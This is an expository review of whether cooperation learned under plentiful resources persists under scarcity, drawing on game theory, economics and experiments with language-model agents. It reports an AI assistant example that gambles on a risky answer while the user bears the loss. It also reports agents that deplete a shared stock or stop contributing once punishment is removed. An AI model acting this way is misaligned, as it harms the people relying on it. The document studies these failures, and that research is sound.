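# Does cooperation learned in plenty survive scarcity?

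## What scarcity changes, and why plenty reveals little about cooperation

Researchers who study cooperation under scarcity want to know whether agents that share and show restraint when there is enough for everyone still do so when there isn't. The agents may be people, such as farmers who draw on one river, or AI systems, such as programs that draw on one pool of computing power. The question matters in practice for AI because developers observe a system in one set of conditions and then use it in others. A system that has always had enough may have behaved well only because it gave up nothing by doing so.

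### Social dilemmas and shared resources

A social dilemma is a situation in which each party gains by acting selfishly but all do worse if everyone does. Game theorists describe the two-player case with four payoffs. Each player receives R (reward) if both cooperate and P (punishment) if both defect, which means acting selfishly. If only one defects, the defector receives T (temptation) and the cooperator S (the "sucker" payoff). Leibo, Zambaldi and colleagues (2017), in *Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning in Sequential Social Dilemmas*, give the usual conditions:

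- R > P and R > S, so that mutual cooperation beats both mutual defection and being exploited.
- 2R > T + S, so that steady cooperation beats an even chance of exploiting or being exploited.
- T > R (greed), or P > S (fear), or both.

In the prisoner's dilemma, with T = 4, R = 3, P = 1 and S = 0, a player has two motives to defect, greed and fear. In Stag Hunt, R rises to 4 and T falls to 3. This removes the greed, and a player defects only for fear that the other will. The formal definition is therefore slightly wider than the everyday one, since it includes a game in which nobody gains by exploiting a cooperator.

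Many social dilemmas involve a common-pool resource, which is a stock that many people can draw on and where whatever one person takes is no longer available to the others. Fisheries, forests and groundwater basins are the standard examples. A fisher who lands an extra tonne keeps all of it, while everyone shares the loss of future fish. Whether this is a dilemma depends on how many fish there are.

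Many of the newer experiments replace the fishers with language-model agents. A language-model agent is a large language model (a system trained on text to produce text) that repeatedly observes a situation and acts in it, through text or tools. *Draining the Energy Commons* (Bracale Syrnikov, Pierucci and colleagues, 2026) uses a definition in which an agent's actions affect later states of the environment, so an agent that takes too much today has less available to it tomorrow.

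### Four things called scarcity

Writers use the word "scarcity" for at least four conditions, and evidence about one of them does not automatically carry over to another.

A low level is a lasting state, as when a river is always small. A resource shock is a sudden fall in what is available, as when a drought halves the river in one season. A resource can also decline gradually, and then the cause matters. Biedenkapp (2026), in *Contextual Intelligence The Next Leap for Reinforcement Learning*, separates conditions that the environment imposes, which mostly hold steady and occasionally jump, from conditions that the agent's own behaviour drives, which drift, as a robot's battery charge does. A shared stock can fall in either way. If its users ran it down, the shortage is already a result of how they treated each other.

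*The mediating role of psychological entitlement* describes what psychologists call relative deprivation as feeling disadvantaged compared with a reference group, often with anger. People can feel this way amid plenty, and a whole village can be poor without feeling it.

Civai, Elbaek and Capraro (2024), in *Why scarcity can both increase and decrease prosocial behaviour*, define scarcity as "the feeling of not having enough of what one needs". This feeling is only loosely related to material circumstances. Elbæk, Mitkidis and colleagues (2023), in *Subjective socioeconomic status and income inequality are associated with self-reported morality*, used a survey that asked people in 67 countries to place themselves on an 11-step ladder of money, education and jobs. They cite a pooled correlation of 0.32 between subjective and objective measures of status, which means that one accounts for about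 a tenth of the variation in the other. Their term "subjective experiences of economic scarcity" includes a perceived lack that arises from social comparison, so it combines feeling short with having less than others. We may learn little from such a ladder about what happens when a harvest fails.

The first three conditions apply fairly easily to software agents. Feeling short has no agreed equivalent in them, although an experimenter can separate how much of the resource there is from what the agent is told about it.

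### The scarcity ratio

A resource's level is low only relative to what people want to take. The scarcity ratio is total demand divided by the most the resource can renew per round. When the ratio is above 1, the resource cannot meet demand indefinitely.

For a living resource the usual model of renewal is logistic growth. From here on, let S stand for the size of the stock (and no longer for the sucker payoff), K for the largest stock the environment can hold, and r for the growth rate. In each round the stock grows by

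rS(1 − S/K).

Growth is close to zero both when the stock is nearly empty, because little is left to reproduce, and when it is nearly full, because there is little room to grow. It peaks at rK/4, when S = K/2.

If K = 100 and r = 0.4, the resource can renew at most 0.4 × 100/4 = 10 units per round. Four agents that need 2 units each demand 8, so the ratio of demand to maximum renewal is 8/10 = 0.8. If r falls to 0.25, the maximum renewal falls to 6.25 units and the ratio rises to 8/6.25 = 1.28. To sustain the resource, the agents must then leave about 22 per cent of their demand unmet, taking roughly 1.56 units each instead of 2. Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues set an equivalent ratio below, at and above 1 in an experiment on a shared energy reserve.

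A ratio below 1 does not guarantee safety. With r = 0.4 and a steady harvest of 8, the stock settles at about 72, where growth equals the harvest. Growth also equals the harvest at a stock of about 28, but if the stock starts below that, the harvest exceeds growth and empties the resource. The ratio also does not reflect how demand is divided. One agent that needs 5 units and three that need 1 each give the same 0.8 as four agents that need 2 each. Where renewal does not depend on the stock, as with a fixed daily quota of computing time, the quota replaces rK/4 in the ratio.

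### What an agent meets when resources fall

In machine learning, a distribution shift is a difference between the conditions in which an agent learned its behaviour and those in which it uses that behaviour. Chen and Xia (2026), in *General Quantification of Covariate and Concept Shifts*, follow the standard division into covariate shift, where the inputs change but the outcome for each input stays the same, and concept shift, where the outcome for a given input changes. These terms come from prediction tasks, but they also apply to agents if "outcome" means the consequence of an act. *The Distribution Shift Problem in Transportation Networks using Reinforcement Learning and AI* (2025) gives the example of a traffic signal that detects the same number of cars in each lane as it did in training, but the traffic then develops quite differently because the wider pattern of trips has changed.

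Both kinds can occur in the commons described above. Suppose the stock drops from 70 to 40 while r stays at 0.4. The agents see an unfamiliar number, but the resource still follows the rule they know. If r falls to 0.25 instead, they may see a familiar stock of 70 and take their usual 2 units each, but the stock will then change differently than before. Biedenkapp gives a minimal version of this problem. An agent chooses 0 or 1 and earns a point only if its choice differs from a hidden context, which is also 0 or 1. The situation looks the same in both contexts, but the right choice in one is wrong in the other, so an agent that cannot observe or infer the context cannot tell which choice is right.

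A real shortage will often bring both changes at once, and the training data alone may not be enough to separate them. Chen and Xia prove that the usual measure of concept shift has no definite value when the new inputs fall outside the range of the old ones. For example, if the stock never fell below 50 during training, the training data don't show what taking 2 units would have done at a stock of 30.

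### Why good conduct in plenty does not tell agents apart

An agent's behaviour is what it does, and its disposition is what it tends to do across situations, including ones nobody has observed yet. A cooperative disposition is a tendency to sacrifice some individual benefit for joint benefit, and not only when the sacrifice is small. Leibo and colleagues make the related point that cooperativeness is a property of policies, meaning whole rules for acting, and not of single acts.

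In the example, the selfish agent takes whatever it needs. The cooperative agent does the same unless the group's total would run the stock down, in which case it takes its share of what the resource can renew. With r = 0.4 and the stock at 72, each takes 2 units in every round. To update the odds that an agent is cooperative, an observer using Bayes' rule multiplies them by the probability that a cooperative agent would act as observed and divides by the probability that a selfish one would. Those probabilities are equal here, so the odds stay the same however many rounds the observer watches. When r falls to 0.25, the selfish agent still takes 2 units but the cooperative one takes 1.56, so even a single round is evidence of which is which.

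Even then the inference needs care, because an agent that takes 2 may simply have failed to work out that renewal has slowed. That would be a lack of capability (what a system can do) and not of propensity (what it tends to do). Romero-Alvarado, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues (2026), in *Capabilities Ain't All You Need*, build a method of measurement on this distinction. In their model an agent has a propensity θ, each test item has a band of propensities from b₁ to b₂ that lead to the right answer, and the chance of success is proportional to

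σ(a(θ − b₁)) × σ(a(b₂ − θ)),

where σ is an S-shaped curve that climbs from 0 to 1 and a sets how steeply it climbs. On some items the band has no limits in either direction. Both factors then equal 1, θ drops out, and every agent passes whatever its tendencies. A commons with more than enough for everyone is an item of this sort.

Leibo and colleagues trained two reinforcement-learning agents, which learn by trial and error from rewards, in a simple computer game where they collected apples. Each agent learned only from its own rewards and could fire a beam that temporarily removed the other. Firing earned no reward itself, and its only benefit was leaving more apples for the agent that fired. When apples grew back faster than an agent could gather them, the agents looked peaceful, and even those that gave heavy weight to future rewards did not learn to attack.

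A measure of cooperative disposition therefore has to make the agent give something up to cooperate. *A Battery for AI Propensity Measurement* (Romero, Li and colleagues, 2026) defines cooperativeness as the tendency to prefer joint outcomes, and grades it by what it takes to override that preference. Moderate incentives are enough near the middle of the scale, only survival-level stakes are enough at level 2, and nothing is enough at level 3. An agent at level 3 keeps cooperating even when that defeats its task, so the top of the scale is not an ideal. An agent at level 0 cooperates when joint work raises expected value and declines when it does not, so in plenty it could pass for a devoted partner. So far the researchers have checked only that their test items agree with their grading scheme, and have not used the items to measure an AI system.

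Aggression in plenty does reveal something about the agents or their instructions, because need is a poor explanation for it. *TerraLingua* (2026), a level comparison (explained below) of language-model agents in a simulated world, found more aggression and territorial behaviour under abundance than in its other resource conditions. One possible explanation is spite, which means accepting a loss to make another worse off with no material gain, though aggression alone does not establish it.

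Generous acts can also mislead. *Cooperation Without Adaptation* (2026) uses a game in which six players hold 40 units each and contribute 0, 2 or 4 to a pool in each of ten rounds. If the pool ends below 120, a catastrophe wipes out everyone's savings with a set probability. When the researchers placed each language model among scripted partners whose behaviour made every contribution a loss, every model contributed something, although giving nothing was the best course, and two kept giving after the outcome was settled. Giving that no longer helps anyone looks more like a fixed habit than concern for the group, and such a habit might survive a shortage or might fail for reasons unrelated to the stakes.

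### Three outcomes, and two ways to study them

Cooperation can go one of three ways after resources fall. Suppose that in plenty, the four agents customarily take their 2 units each and together make up the shortfall of any member whose supply fails.

The cooperative behaviour may persist, with the agents covering for one another as before. It may also change form while the joint benefit survives. For example, the agents might drop the mutual cover, agree to take 1.56 units each and keep the stock alive. Or it may break down, with agents taking what they can until the stock is gone. An observer who looks only for the old custom will mistake a change of form for a breakdown. Such an observer could also think cooperation is still working when four agents keep taking 2 units each, even though they are emptying the stock.

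We can call a collapse a breakdown of cooperation only if we know the agents could have avoided it. To check this, we can compute a sustaining benchmark, a course of action that keeps the resource going under the same rules. Here the benchmark is 1.56 units per agent, provided the stock is at least 50 when the cut begins. If every agent needed the full 2 units to survive, no sustainable course of action would keep all four alive, and we could infer little about their dispositions from the collapse.

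Researchers look for these outcomes with two designs. A level comparison studies separate groups that live or play in rich and poor conditions. A shift test changes the resource level under the same agents and compares before with after. The difference is easy to state in symbols. Write B(x, y) for the behaviour of agents that became used to level x and now act at level y. A level comparison of agents that have adapted to their own conditions measures

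B(poor, poor) − B(rich, rich),

while a shift test that starts in plenty measures

B(rich, poor) − B(rich, rich).

The two agree only if agents used to plenty behave in a shortage exactly as agents used to shortage do, and whether they do is the question here. Groups with long experience of shortage may have worked out rules for handling it, or they may just as easily have learned to fight.

The apple game was a level comparison. Leibo and colleagues trained agents separately at each rate of regrowth, for 40 million steps, and found more aggression where apples were scarce. This shows what learning in scarcity produces, but not what a pair of agents trained in plenty would do if the apples stopped growing back. Experiments that start fresh copies of one language model at different resource levels, as the energy-reserve study did, are also level comparisons, because no group has experienced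 plenty before facing scarcity.

Field studies of people can be either shift tests or level comparisons. Civai and colleagues review experiments that compare farmers' behaviour in the lean season and after the harvest. The comparison is a shift test if the same farmers take part in both seasons, and a level comparison if different ones do. Even with the same farmers, workload, debts and other things change with the season as well as food, so a difference in behaviour may not be an effect of scarcity.

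## How scarcity alters the incentives to cooperate or fight

A shortage changes which actions benefit people or programs most, even if their dispositions don't change. We need to know what a purely self-interested agent would have done in the same situation before we can treat a drop in cooperation as evidence about an agent's disposition. Economists, biologists and computer scientists have modeled this and reached different conclusions.

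### A shorter future

Two self-interested players can keep up cooperation if they meet repeatedly, because a player who defects today loses the other's cooperation later. Suppose each player cooperates until the other defects, and from then on always defects. Let δ, a number between 0 and 1, be the weight a player gives to the next round relative to this one. It reflects both the player's patience and the chance that there will be a next round. A player who keeps cooperating receives R every round, which is worth

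R + δR + δ²R + … = R/(1 − δ).

A player who defects receives T once and P in every later round, which is worth

T + δP/(1 − δ).

Cooperation pays if the first sum is at least as large as the second. Multiplying both by 1 − δ gives R ≥ (1 − δ)T + δP, which rearranges to

δ ≥ (T − R)/(T − P).

Suppose two players repeat a game in which mutual cooperation gives each of them 3 points per round, mutual defection gives each 1, and a player who defects against a cooperator earns 5. If one defection ends cooperation for good, cooperating is the better choice when each player weights the next round by more than (5 − 3)/(5 − 1) = 0.5 relative to the current one. If that weight is 0.9 in good times, cooperating is worth 30 points in total and defecting is worth 14. If a shortage then leaves only an even chance that the players survive from one round to the next, the weight falls to 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.45.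 Cooperating is now worth about 5.5 and defecting about 5.8, although the payoffs within each round haven't changed.

The danger has to last for this to happen. If the survival chance is 0.5 for one round and then returns to normal, a player who cooperates through the bad round can expect 3 + 0.45 × 30 = 16.5, while a defector can expect 5 + 0.45 × 10 = 9.5. One bad round would make defection pay only if the chance of surviving it were below one in nine. In this model, lasting scarcity threatens cooperation much more than a shock that everyone expects to pass.

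A psychological effect may weaken that conclusion. *Negative Income Shocks Increase Discount Rates* reports an experiment in which a fall in income made participants value the present more relative to the future, while a low income without a fall did not. If people generally react this way, δ drops after a shock even when nobody's survival is in doubt.

Scarcity can also change the payoffs. Cutting them all by the same proportion doesn't change the threshold. But if only the payoff for mutual defection falls, say from P = 1 to P = 0 because an overfished lake no longer feeds anyone, the threshold drops to 2/5 = 0.4. Players with a δ of 0.45 then have reason to cooperate again.

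### Sharing as insurance

Need gives people a reason to share if their bad luck comes at different times. For example, two households might have independent harvests, each with an even chance of being good (10 units of food) or bad (2 units). If they pool their harvests and split them equally, each household still averages 6 units, but it gets only 2 units in a quarter of years instead of half. If a household needs 5 units to get through the year, pooling halves its risk of going hungry.

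Two households that pool their harvests benefit only in years when one harvest succeeds and the other fails. If drought always ruins both at once, those years never occur and pooling gives the households nothing. A regional drought can therefore end a sharing arrangement that worked well for years, even if no one becomes less generous.

Such an arrangement may break down well before the harvests coincide completely, because the lucky household has to hand over 4 units today in return for help later. Suppose that the benefit of food rises with the square root of the amount, so that a unit is worth more to a hungry household, and that a household that refuses to share is permanently excluded from the pool. The lucky household then gains by sharing only if its δ is at least about 0.90. If the harvests differ in a quarter of years instead of half, its δ must be at least about 0.95.

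When resources fall overall, pooling harvests can make households go hungry more often. If harvests halve to 5 or 1 while each household still needs 5, a household on its own goes hungry in half of years. A household that pools with another goes hungry in three quarters of them, because splitting one good and one bad harvest leaves both with 3.

Mazzolini and Celani (2019), in *Generosity, Selfishness and Exploitation as Optimal Greedy Strategies for Resource Sharing*, analyse a game with a similar threshold. They took the idea from vampire bats, which fail to find blood on about 18 per cent of nights and can starve after two such nights in a row. In each round one of two animals forages, then either splits the food equally or keeps the larger part. An animal that eats too little brings back nothing if it is the forager in the next round. Although each animal cares only about its own intake,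 sharing is the best strategy when the animals look far enough ahead, are about equally likely to be the forager, and live where food is abundant.

In the game, each of the two animals needs half a unit of food to stay fit to forage. If the forager brings home 1 unit, an equal split keeps both fit. If it brings home 0.9, an equal split leaves both too weak to gather food again, while keeping most of the food saves one of them. Scarcity therefore encourages sharing only while there is enough food for sharing to save an animal.

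### When fighting costs less

The parties can try to take what the others have instead of withholding help. A common argument is that hardship leads to violence because poor people have little to lose by fighting. Economists call this loss, which is mainly income from peaceful work, the opportunity cost of fighting.

The trouble with the argument is that hardship also reduces what there is to win. In the contest model, the economists' standard account of fighting, two sides divide their effort between producing and arming, and the winner takes everything that both have produced. Suppose each side has 10 hours and produces w per hour, and its chance of winning equals its share of the total arms. If one side arms for g hours and the other for h, the first can expect

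g/(g + h) × w(20 − g − h).

When each side chooses its best reply to the other, both spend 5 hours on arming, whatever the value of w. An hour of arming takes away less output in a poor economy, but victory also brings in less, so w cancels out. *Mutual Fears and Civil War*, a research summary from the Oxford programme iiG, describes standard contest models as "income-neutral" for this reason. It adds that in the main rival models, where war results from failed bargaining, a bigger prize makes fighting more attractive. Neither approach fits the two patterns that the summary draws from the empirical literature: civil wars happen mostly in poor countries and tend to begin just after bad economic shocks.

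*Economic Shocks and Civil War* (Chassang and Padró i Miquel, 2009) shows that a low opportunity cost of fighting does not explain why civil war is more common in persistently poor countries, but can explain why it follows temporary falls in income. *Estimating the Effect of Transitory Economic Shocks on Civil Conflict* (Ciccone, 2013) summarizes the argument. Lasting low productivity reduces both what people give up by fighting and what they gain by winning, whereas a temporary fall in income reduces only what they give up.

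Suppose two groups each earn 100 a year and value each year's income at 0.6 times the previous year's. A group that strikes first wins with probability 0.6. Fighting destroys half of the groups' combined income that year, and the winner takes the other half plus both groups' incomes in every later year. In a normal year, peace is worth 100/(1 − 0.6) = 250 to each group. Striking first is worth 0.6 × (100 + 0.6 × 500) = 240, so neither group attacks.

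| | Income this year | Income in later years | Value of peace | Value of striking first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal year | 100 | 100 | 250 | 240 |
| Lasting poverty | 50 | 50 | 125 | 120 |
| Temporary shock | 50 | 100 | 200 | 210 |

Lasting poverty halves the value of both cooperating and fighting, so cooperating remains the better choice. A temporary shock makes fighting the better choice, because the attacker gives up one poor year's income for a chance at many good years.

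War destroys wealth that the groups could otherwise divide, and in a normal year they can strike a bargain to avoid it. Peace is then worth 500 in total, and each group needs at least 240 to accept it. After the shock, peace is worth 400 in total and each group can get 210 by striking first, so no division satisfies both. This result depends on the advantage of striking first. Without it, each group would have an even chance of winning, and an attack after the shock would be worth only 175.

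Scarcity is more likely to lead to war when groups fear attack. In *Mutual fear and civil war* (Chassang and Padró i Miquel 2008), a group that mobilises gives up peacetime income but gains protection against attack and a chance to seize resources. In the example, suppose that a group attacked while at peace wins with probability 0.4, and that the odds are even if both attack. In a normal year, a group does better to strike first if it thinks the chance of being attacked is above 20 per cent. If this year's income falls to 80, a group that is sure the other will stay at peace still does slightly better not to attack, but the threshold for striking first drops to just over 5 per cent. A mild shock can therefore start a war that neither group would have started if it had been sure the other would not attack.

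The argument is hard to test because many economic shocks have lasting effects and so shrink the prize as well. Ciccone proposes testing it with rainfall, whose effects on income soon fade, though his own analysis of African data found less conflict after bad rains. The argument also assumes that the groups are fighting over the same income that the shock reduces. If they are fighting over a mine that keeps its value while farm incomes collapse for good, they give up less income by fighting but the prize is just as large, so lasting poverty can encourage war too.

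### When the shortage changes the game

In the models so far, the players choose their actions by looking ahead. Biologists also study populations of simple organisms that don't look ahead, where a behaviour spreads if the organisms that have it reproduce faster. In these populations, scarcity can protect cooperators by starving those that prey on them.

*Scarcity may promote cooperation in populations of simple agents* (Requejo and Camacho, 2018) models agents that each hold either one unit of a resource or none. Defectors attack others at random and steal their unit. A defector needs a unit of its own to attack, and loses it with probability q each time. Cooperators never attack. All agents receive new units from the environment at the same rate. An agent that gets a second unit splits into two, and random deaths keep the population constant.

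The outcome depends on q and on β, the rate of attack divided by the rate at which resources arrive. With q = 0.5, cooperators die out if β is below 7.58. Above that value they survive alongside defectors, and their share of the population grows as resources become scarcer. For other values of q the critical β is close to 1/q³, so cooperators survive more easily when attackers lose more by attacking, but they never take over completely.

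This is surprising, because a high β can also mean that defectors attack more often. Requejo and Camacho's explanation is that few defectors hold a unit when resources are scarce, so few can attack at any moment. Defectors also rob one another, which further reduces the number who can attack. Below a certain number, the attackers can no longer wipe out the cooperators.

The result, in which "cooperation" means only not stealing, depends on the population's size being fixed. In earlier models by the same researchers, a smaller supply of resources shrank the population without changing its mix of types. The agents also have no memory, can't recognise one another and meet at random, so the model applies better to microbes than to farmers or language models.

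The model also compares levels of β. Each has its own stable mix of types, which the population reaches from any starting point that includes both types. Scarcity can preserve cooperators in this model. But offspring always copy their parent's behaviour, so a shortage can't bring cooperators back if a long period of plenty has already removed the last one from a finite population.

In *An oscillating tragedy of the commons in replicator dynamics with game-environment feedback*, Weitz, Eksin and colleagues (2016) add the effect of behaviour on the resource. When the resource is full, players face a prisoner's dilemma with the payoffs used above (T = 5, R = 3, P = 1 and a sucker payoff of 0). When it is empty, the two strategies swap payoffs. A cooperator then earns 5 with another cooperator and 1 with a defector, while a defector earns 3 with a cooperator and 0 with another defector, so cooperating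 earns more whatever the other player does. In between, the payoffs are a weighted mix of the two sets. Cooperators restore the resource, defectors degrade it, and whichever strategy earns more spreads.

With these numbers, cooperators gain ground when the resource is less than half full and lose ground when it is more than half full. This creates an endless cycle in which cooperators multiply while the resource is depleted and restore it, defectors then take over and run it down, and cooperators multiply again. With less symmetrical payoffs, the swings can grow until the resource is almost totally depleted in every cycle, or they can die away and leave it at a middling level. Which of these happens doesn't depend on how fast the resource changes relative to the mix of cooperators and defectors.

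The assumption that cooperation pays in the depleted state carries much of the weight. Weitz and colleagues give the example of bacteria that produce a costly nutrient which others can use, and which may have an advantage when that nutrient is scarce. A fisher who leaves the last fish in the lake while everyone else keeps fishing has no such advantage. The researchers therefore keep the prisoner's dilemma in the full state and work through every possible ordering of payoffs in the depleted one:

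- If cooperating pays there whatever others do, the system either cycles or settles with the resource partly intact.
- If it pays only when others defect, the resource may survive, or it may stay depleted despite a lasting minority of cooperators.
- If it pays only when others cooperate, the resource collapses.
- If it never pays, the resource collapses.

The third case is a Stag Hunt. If there are enough cooperators when the resource is depleted, they can keep cooperating and restore it. But once it is full, defectors take over and run it down again. The population then enters the next shortage with almost no cooperators, and nobody gains by being the first to cooperate again. A group that entered the shortage cooperating could have survived it, but this group stopped cooperating during the period of plenty.

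### Close to ruin

A party about to run out of resources may also change how it treats risk. *Emergent Risk Awareness in Rational Agents under Resource Constraints* (Jarne Ornia, Bishop and colleagues, 2025) studies this with a "survival bandit", in which an agent repeatedly chooses among gambles. Each gain or loss changes the agent's budget, and the process stops when the budget reaches zero. The agent tries to maximise its total reward and has no built-in preference for risk or safety.

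An agent with a budget of b can't lose more than b, so it doesn't bear the worst losses in full, just as the owners of a limited liability company don't. This encourages gambling, but an agent that runs out also loses all its future rewards, which encourages caution. A low budget therefore favors caution when many rounds remain and gambling when few do. An agent whose budget can cover the worst loss in every remaining round picks the action with the highest average reward.

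In their main example, an AI assistant helps a person with limited patience, and the budget represents the person's accumulated satisfaction. A satisfied reaction adds 10, a neutral one adds 1, a dissatisfied one subtracts 20 and a very dissatisfied one subtracts 100. The assistant can ask a clarifying question, which always gets a neutral reaction. A moderate answer satisfies the person with probability 0.9 and dissatisfies them with probability 0.1, for an average of 7. An extremely detailed answer satisfies them with probability 0.95 and leaves them very dissatisfied with probability 0.05, for an average of 4.5.

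If the budget is now 10 and one round is left, any bad reaction ends the conversation, and the assistant loses only the 10 it has. To the assistant, the moderate answer is worth 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 10 = 8 and the extreme answer is worth 0.95 × 10 − 0.05 × 10 = 9. It therefore gives the extreme answer, even though the person would do better on average with the moderate one and bears the whole loss of 100 if things go wrong.

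Changing the penalty for the worst outcome from −100 to −1,000 makes no difference to an agent that can lose only 10. Jarne Ornia and colleagues show that the designer can always rule out a bad outcome by rewarding an alternative, provided that some other action shares no possible outcomes with the risky one. Here the designer could add more than 8 points to the neutral reaction, so that the assistant asks a question instead. That avoids the disaster, but in this example the person gets an average of 1 point instead of the 7 that the moderate answer would have given. The agent can also serve the person poorly when it plans for a shorter period than the person cares about, because an agent near ruin with a short plan gambles where one with a longer plan would play safe.

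The researchers also put a simple version to five language models, starting each with a budget of $1. A silver coin always pays $1, while a gold coin wins or loses $10 with equal probability. Over three rounds, choosing gold first gives an expected final sum of $6.88, compared with $6.50 for silver. Over ten rounds, silver is better. The three models built for step-by-step reasoning chose gold in the short game and silver in the long one, while the other two chose silver in both. When told to answer quickly, the reasoning models chose silver in the short game too. The researchers present this as an illustration, not a statistical result, and all five models are now well behind the best systems.

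The survival bandit has only one agent, so how it applies to cooperation depends on whether cooperating is the safe choice or the risky one. If cooperation brings a steady income and raiding a neighbour is a gamble, an agent near ruin with little time left has reason to raid. But trusting someone can also be a gamble. Suppose that each player in the prisoner's dilemma above uses up 1 unit per round to stay alive. A player with 1 unit left survives mutual defection, which yields 1, but not being exploited, which yields 0. Unless it trusts its partner, that player has good reason to defect out of fear rather than greed, even if it expects a long future.

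### What decides the direction

In theory, scarcity can encourage either cooperation or fighting. A temporary shock, for example, has opposite effects in repeated-game and contest models because the gains come at different times. Someone who cheats a partner gains now but loses later, when the partner retaliates, so the prospect of better years is a reason to keep cooperating through a bad one. Conquering a rival brings losses now and gains later, so the same prospect is a reason to attack. Much therefore depends on whether the injured party will still be able to respond.

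Lasting scarcity weakens cooperation that depends on future rewards if it keeps the parties in danger. But it gives them no extra reason to fight if what they could win shrinks along with their incomes. Sharing depends on whether losses hit people at different times and whether enough remains to keep both sides going. When users renew the resource themselves, cooperation depends largely on whether a user benefits from restraint while the resource is depleted, even if others show none. Rules that reward restraint or punish overuse can create that benefit. Whether an agent close to ruin cooperates depends on how far ahead it plans, whether cooperating is its safer option, and who bears the losses it can't cover.

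Researchers can work out most of these conditions before an experiment begins and use them to predict what a purely selfish agent would do before and after resources fall. If that agent would also share less after the cut, a drop in sharing is weak evidence that the participants' cooperation was shallow. The evidence would be stronger if participants stopped sharing even though it still served their own interests.

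## What agents learn in plenty, and how it fails to carry over

Cooperation can break down after resources fall, even where it would still benefit agents, because they act on what they learned when resources were plentiful. How they respond depends on exactly what they learned, which often can't be determined from their behaviour in plenty.

### Two senses of "learned"

Training fixes part of an AI system's behaviour in its parameters, the numbers that determine how it responds. These stay the same after training, however people use the system. Agents can also learn during a single interaction. For example, four language-model agents might share a stock for twenty rounds and settle on taking 2 units each. That norm exists only in the record of past rounds that they read before each move, so fresh copies of the same model would start without it.

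The two kinds of learning need different experiments. Researchers would study the effect of training by training agents in plenty, freezing their parameters and then testing them under scarcity. To study a norm, they would let agents interact in plenty and cut the supply of resources partway through. Both are shift tests, and an agent could pass one and fail the other.

In *Avalon-M1*, Zarov, Course and colleagues (2026) followed cooperation both over the course of training and within individual games. They trained copies of one language model to work together as a company of up to nine agents, and rewarded every copy for the group's total result. At intervals they saved the model and had copies of it play games that were not part of its training. One was a public goods game, in which each player chooses how much of an endowment to put into a pool that benefits everyone. Every saved version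 opened generously. But from training step 150 onwards, 71 per cent of runs ended with nobody contributing in the final round, compared with 23 per cent at step 100. Measuring only the opening moves would have missed this effect of training.

### The same harvest from a slower resource

The shared stock from the first section shows how a harmless custom can turn harmful. Four agents take 2 units each, 8 in total, from a stock of 72.4. The next round's stock is

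S(t+1) = S(t) + rS(t)(1 − S(t)/100) − 8.

At r = 0.4, growth is almost exactly 8, so the stock holds steady. If r falls to 0.25, growth drops to about 5 and the stock starts to shrink. The agents don't change their behavior, and the stock runs out in round 28.

| Rounds after the change | Stock left | Largest steady take per agent that would still save the stock |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 72.4 | 1.56 |
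| 12 | 47.1 | 1.56 |
| 20 | 30.9 | 1.33 |
| 24 | 18.3 | 0.93 |
| 26 | 9.0 | 0.51 |
| 28 | 0 | 0 |

These agents would pass a short test. After 12 rounds about 47 units remain, and the decline has slowed from 3 units in the first round to about 1.75, because growth rises as the stock falls toward 50. Once the stock drops below 50, growth weakens and the losses speed up. After 12 rounds the agents could still save the stock with the same cut that would have worked at the start, but after 24 rounds they would have to give up more than half of what they take.

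### Habit, reciprocity and concern for the group

Agents that take 2 units each in plenty could have learned at least three different rules:

- A fixed habit: take 2 units whatever happens.
- A strategy conditional on others: take the average of what the other agents took last time.
- Concern for the joint outcome: take 2 units unless the group's total would run the stock down, and otherwise take an equal share of what the resource can renew.

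Before r changes, all three kinds of agent behave the same way. Afterwards, a group of habitual agents empties the stock, and so does a group of conditional agents, because each one sees the others still taking 2. Only the agents that care about the joint outcome cut back to 1.56.

The first two rules produce different results in mixed groups. If one agent that cares about the joint outcome shares the stock with three habitual agents, the total take falls only to 7.56 units, and the stock runs out in round 34 instead of round 28. If its partners are conditional, they reduce their take too. By the sixth round they take about 1.62 units each, and the stock survives. Reciprocity can therefore get a group through a shortage, but only if some agent cuts its take first.

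Real agents can combine these rules in odd ways. *Cooperation Without Adaptation*, in which six players must fill a pool to avoid a possible catastrophe, varied the probability of that catastrophe from zero to certainty. If players care only about average payoffs, the group does best to contribute nothing when the risk is below 50 per cent and just enough to reach the target when it is above. In an earlier experiment where people played the same game, half of the groups met the target at a risk of 90 per cent, and none did at 10 per cent. Four of the five language models contributed roughly an equal share at every risk above zero. Four of the five also contributed at zero risk, when giving helped nobody.

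The models did respond to one another, so their behaviour was not simply a fixed habit. When the researchers grouped each model with five scripted partners, the partners' behaviour explained 69 to 92 per cent of the variation in what four of the models gave. The level of risk, including its interaction with partner type, explained at most 5 per cent.

In separate questions, three models mostly identified which strategy paid better at each risk level, yet they kept contributing about the same amount, so ignorance doesn't fully explain their giving. A strong dislike of risk could explain steady giving at low risk, but not at zero risk. Two models each gave about 20 of their 40 units at zero risk, but gave almost nothing when the prompt said that only the player's own payoff mattered. Because one sentence in the prompt could nearly eliminate this giving, it is a weak basis for predicting what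 a model will do in a real shortage.

### Five ways carry-over can fail

In the 28-round example, the agents kept to their agreed 2 units until the end, but taking that amount became harmful.

An agent may also want to preserve the resource but be unable to work out the new limit. *Can LLM-Augmented autonomous agents cooperate?* (2024) had language-model agents share one apple tree. Agents given a cooperative personality gathered apples more slowly than agents given a selfish one or none, and their apples lasted slightly longer, but no group harvested sustainably. The researchers blamed the agents' poor understanding of the world and their inability to communicate and coordinate. The best models are now far more capable, but the problem remains if agents can't observe how fast the resource renews.

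Stating the limit removes this difficulty. In a fishing game, Zarov and colleagues told the agents the sustainable quota. At every stage of training, the agents asked for between 1.00 and 1.06 times the quota, and the stock never collapsed. This is good evidence that the model will keep to a limit it is given, but it doesn't show whether the model would detect that a quota set in good years had become too high.

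Scarcity may change the incentives, and an agent that learned to cooperate because it gained by doing so may then correctly conclude that it no longer gains. The public goods game in *Avalon-M1* suggests how sharp such a change can be. When players could punish one another, contributions stayed at 94 to 97 per cent of the endowment throughout training. When they could not, the version saved at step 150 contributed 31 per cent. If a shortage left a group without the resources to punish, a model like this might stop contributing even though its parameters had not changed.

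Partners can change too, as when a drought brings new herders to a well. Six copies of Google's Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite never missed the target in the collective-risk game, because almost every copy gave exactly its fair share. When the researchers replaced one copy with Qwen3-235B, a model that usually gives nothing in the last round, the groups succeeded in only 11 of 30 games, because they had in effect learned to rely on every member giving its share. Groups of models that habitually gave more than their share could still reach the target with the same partner.

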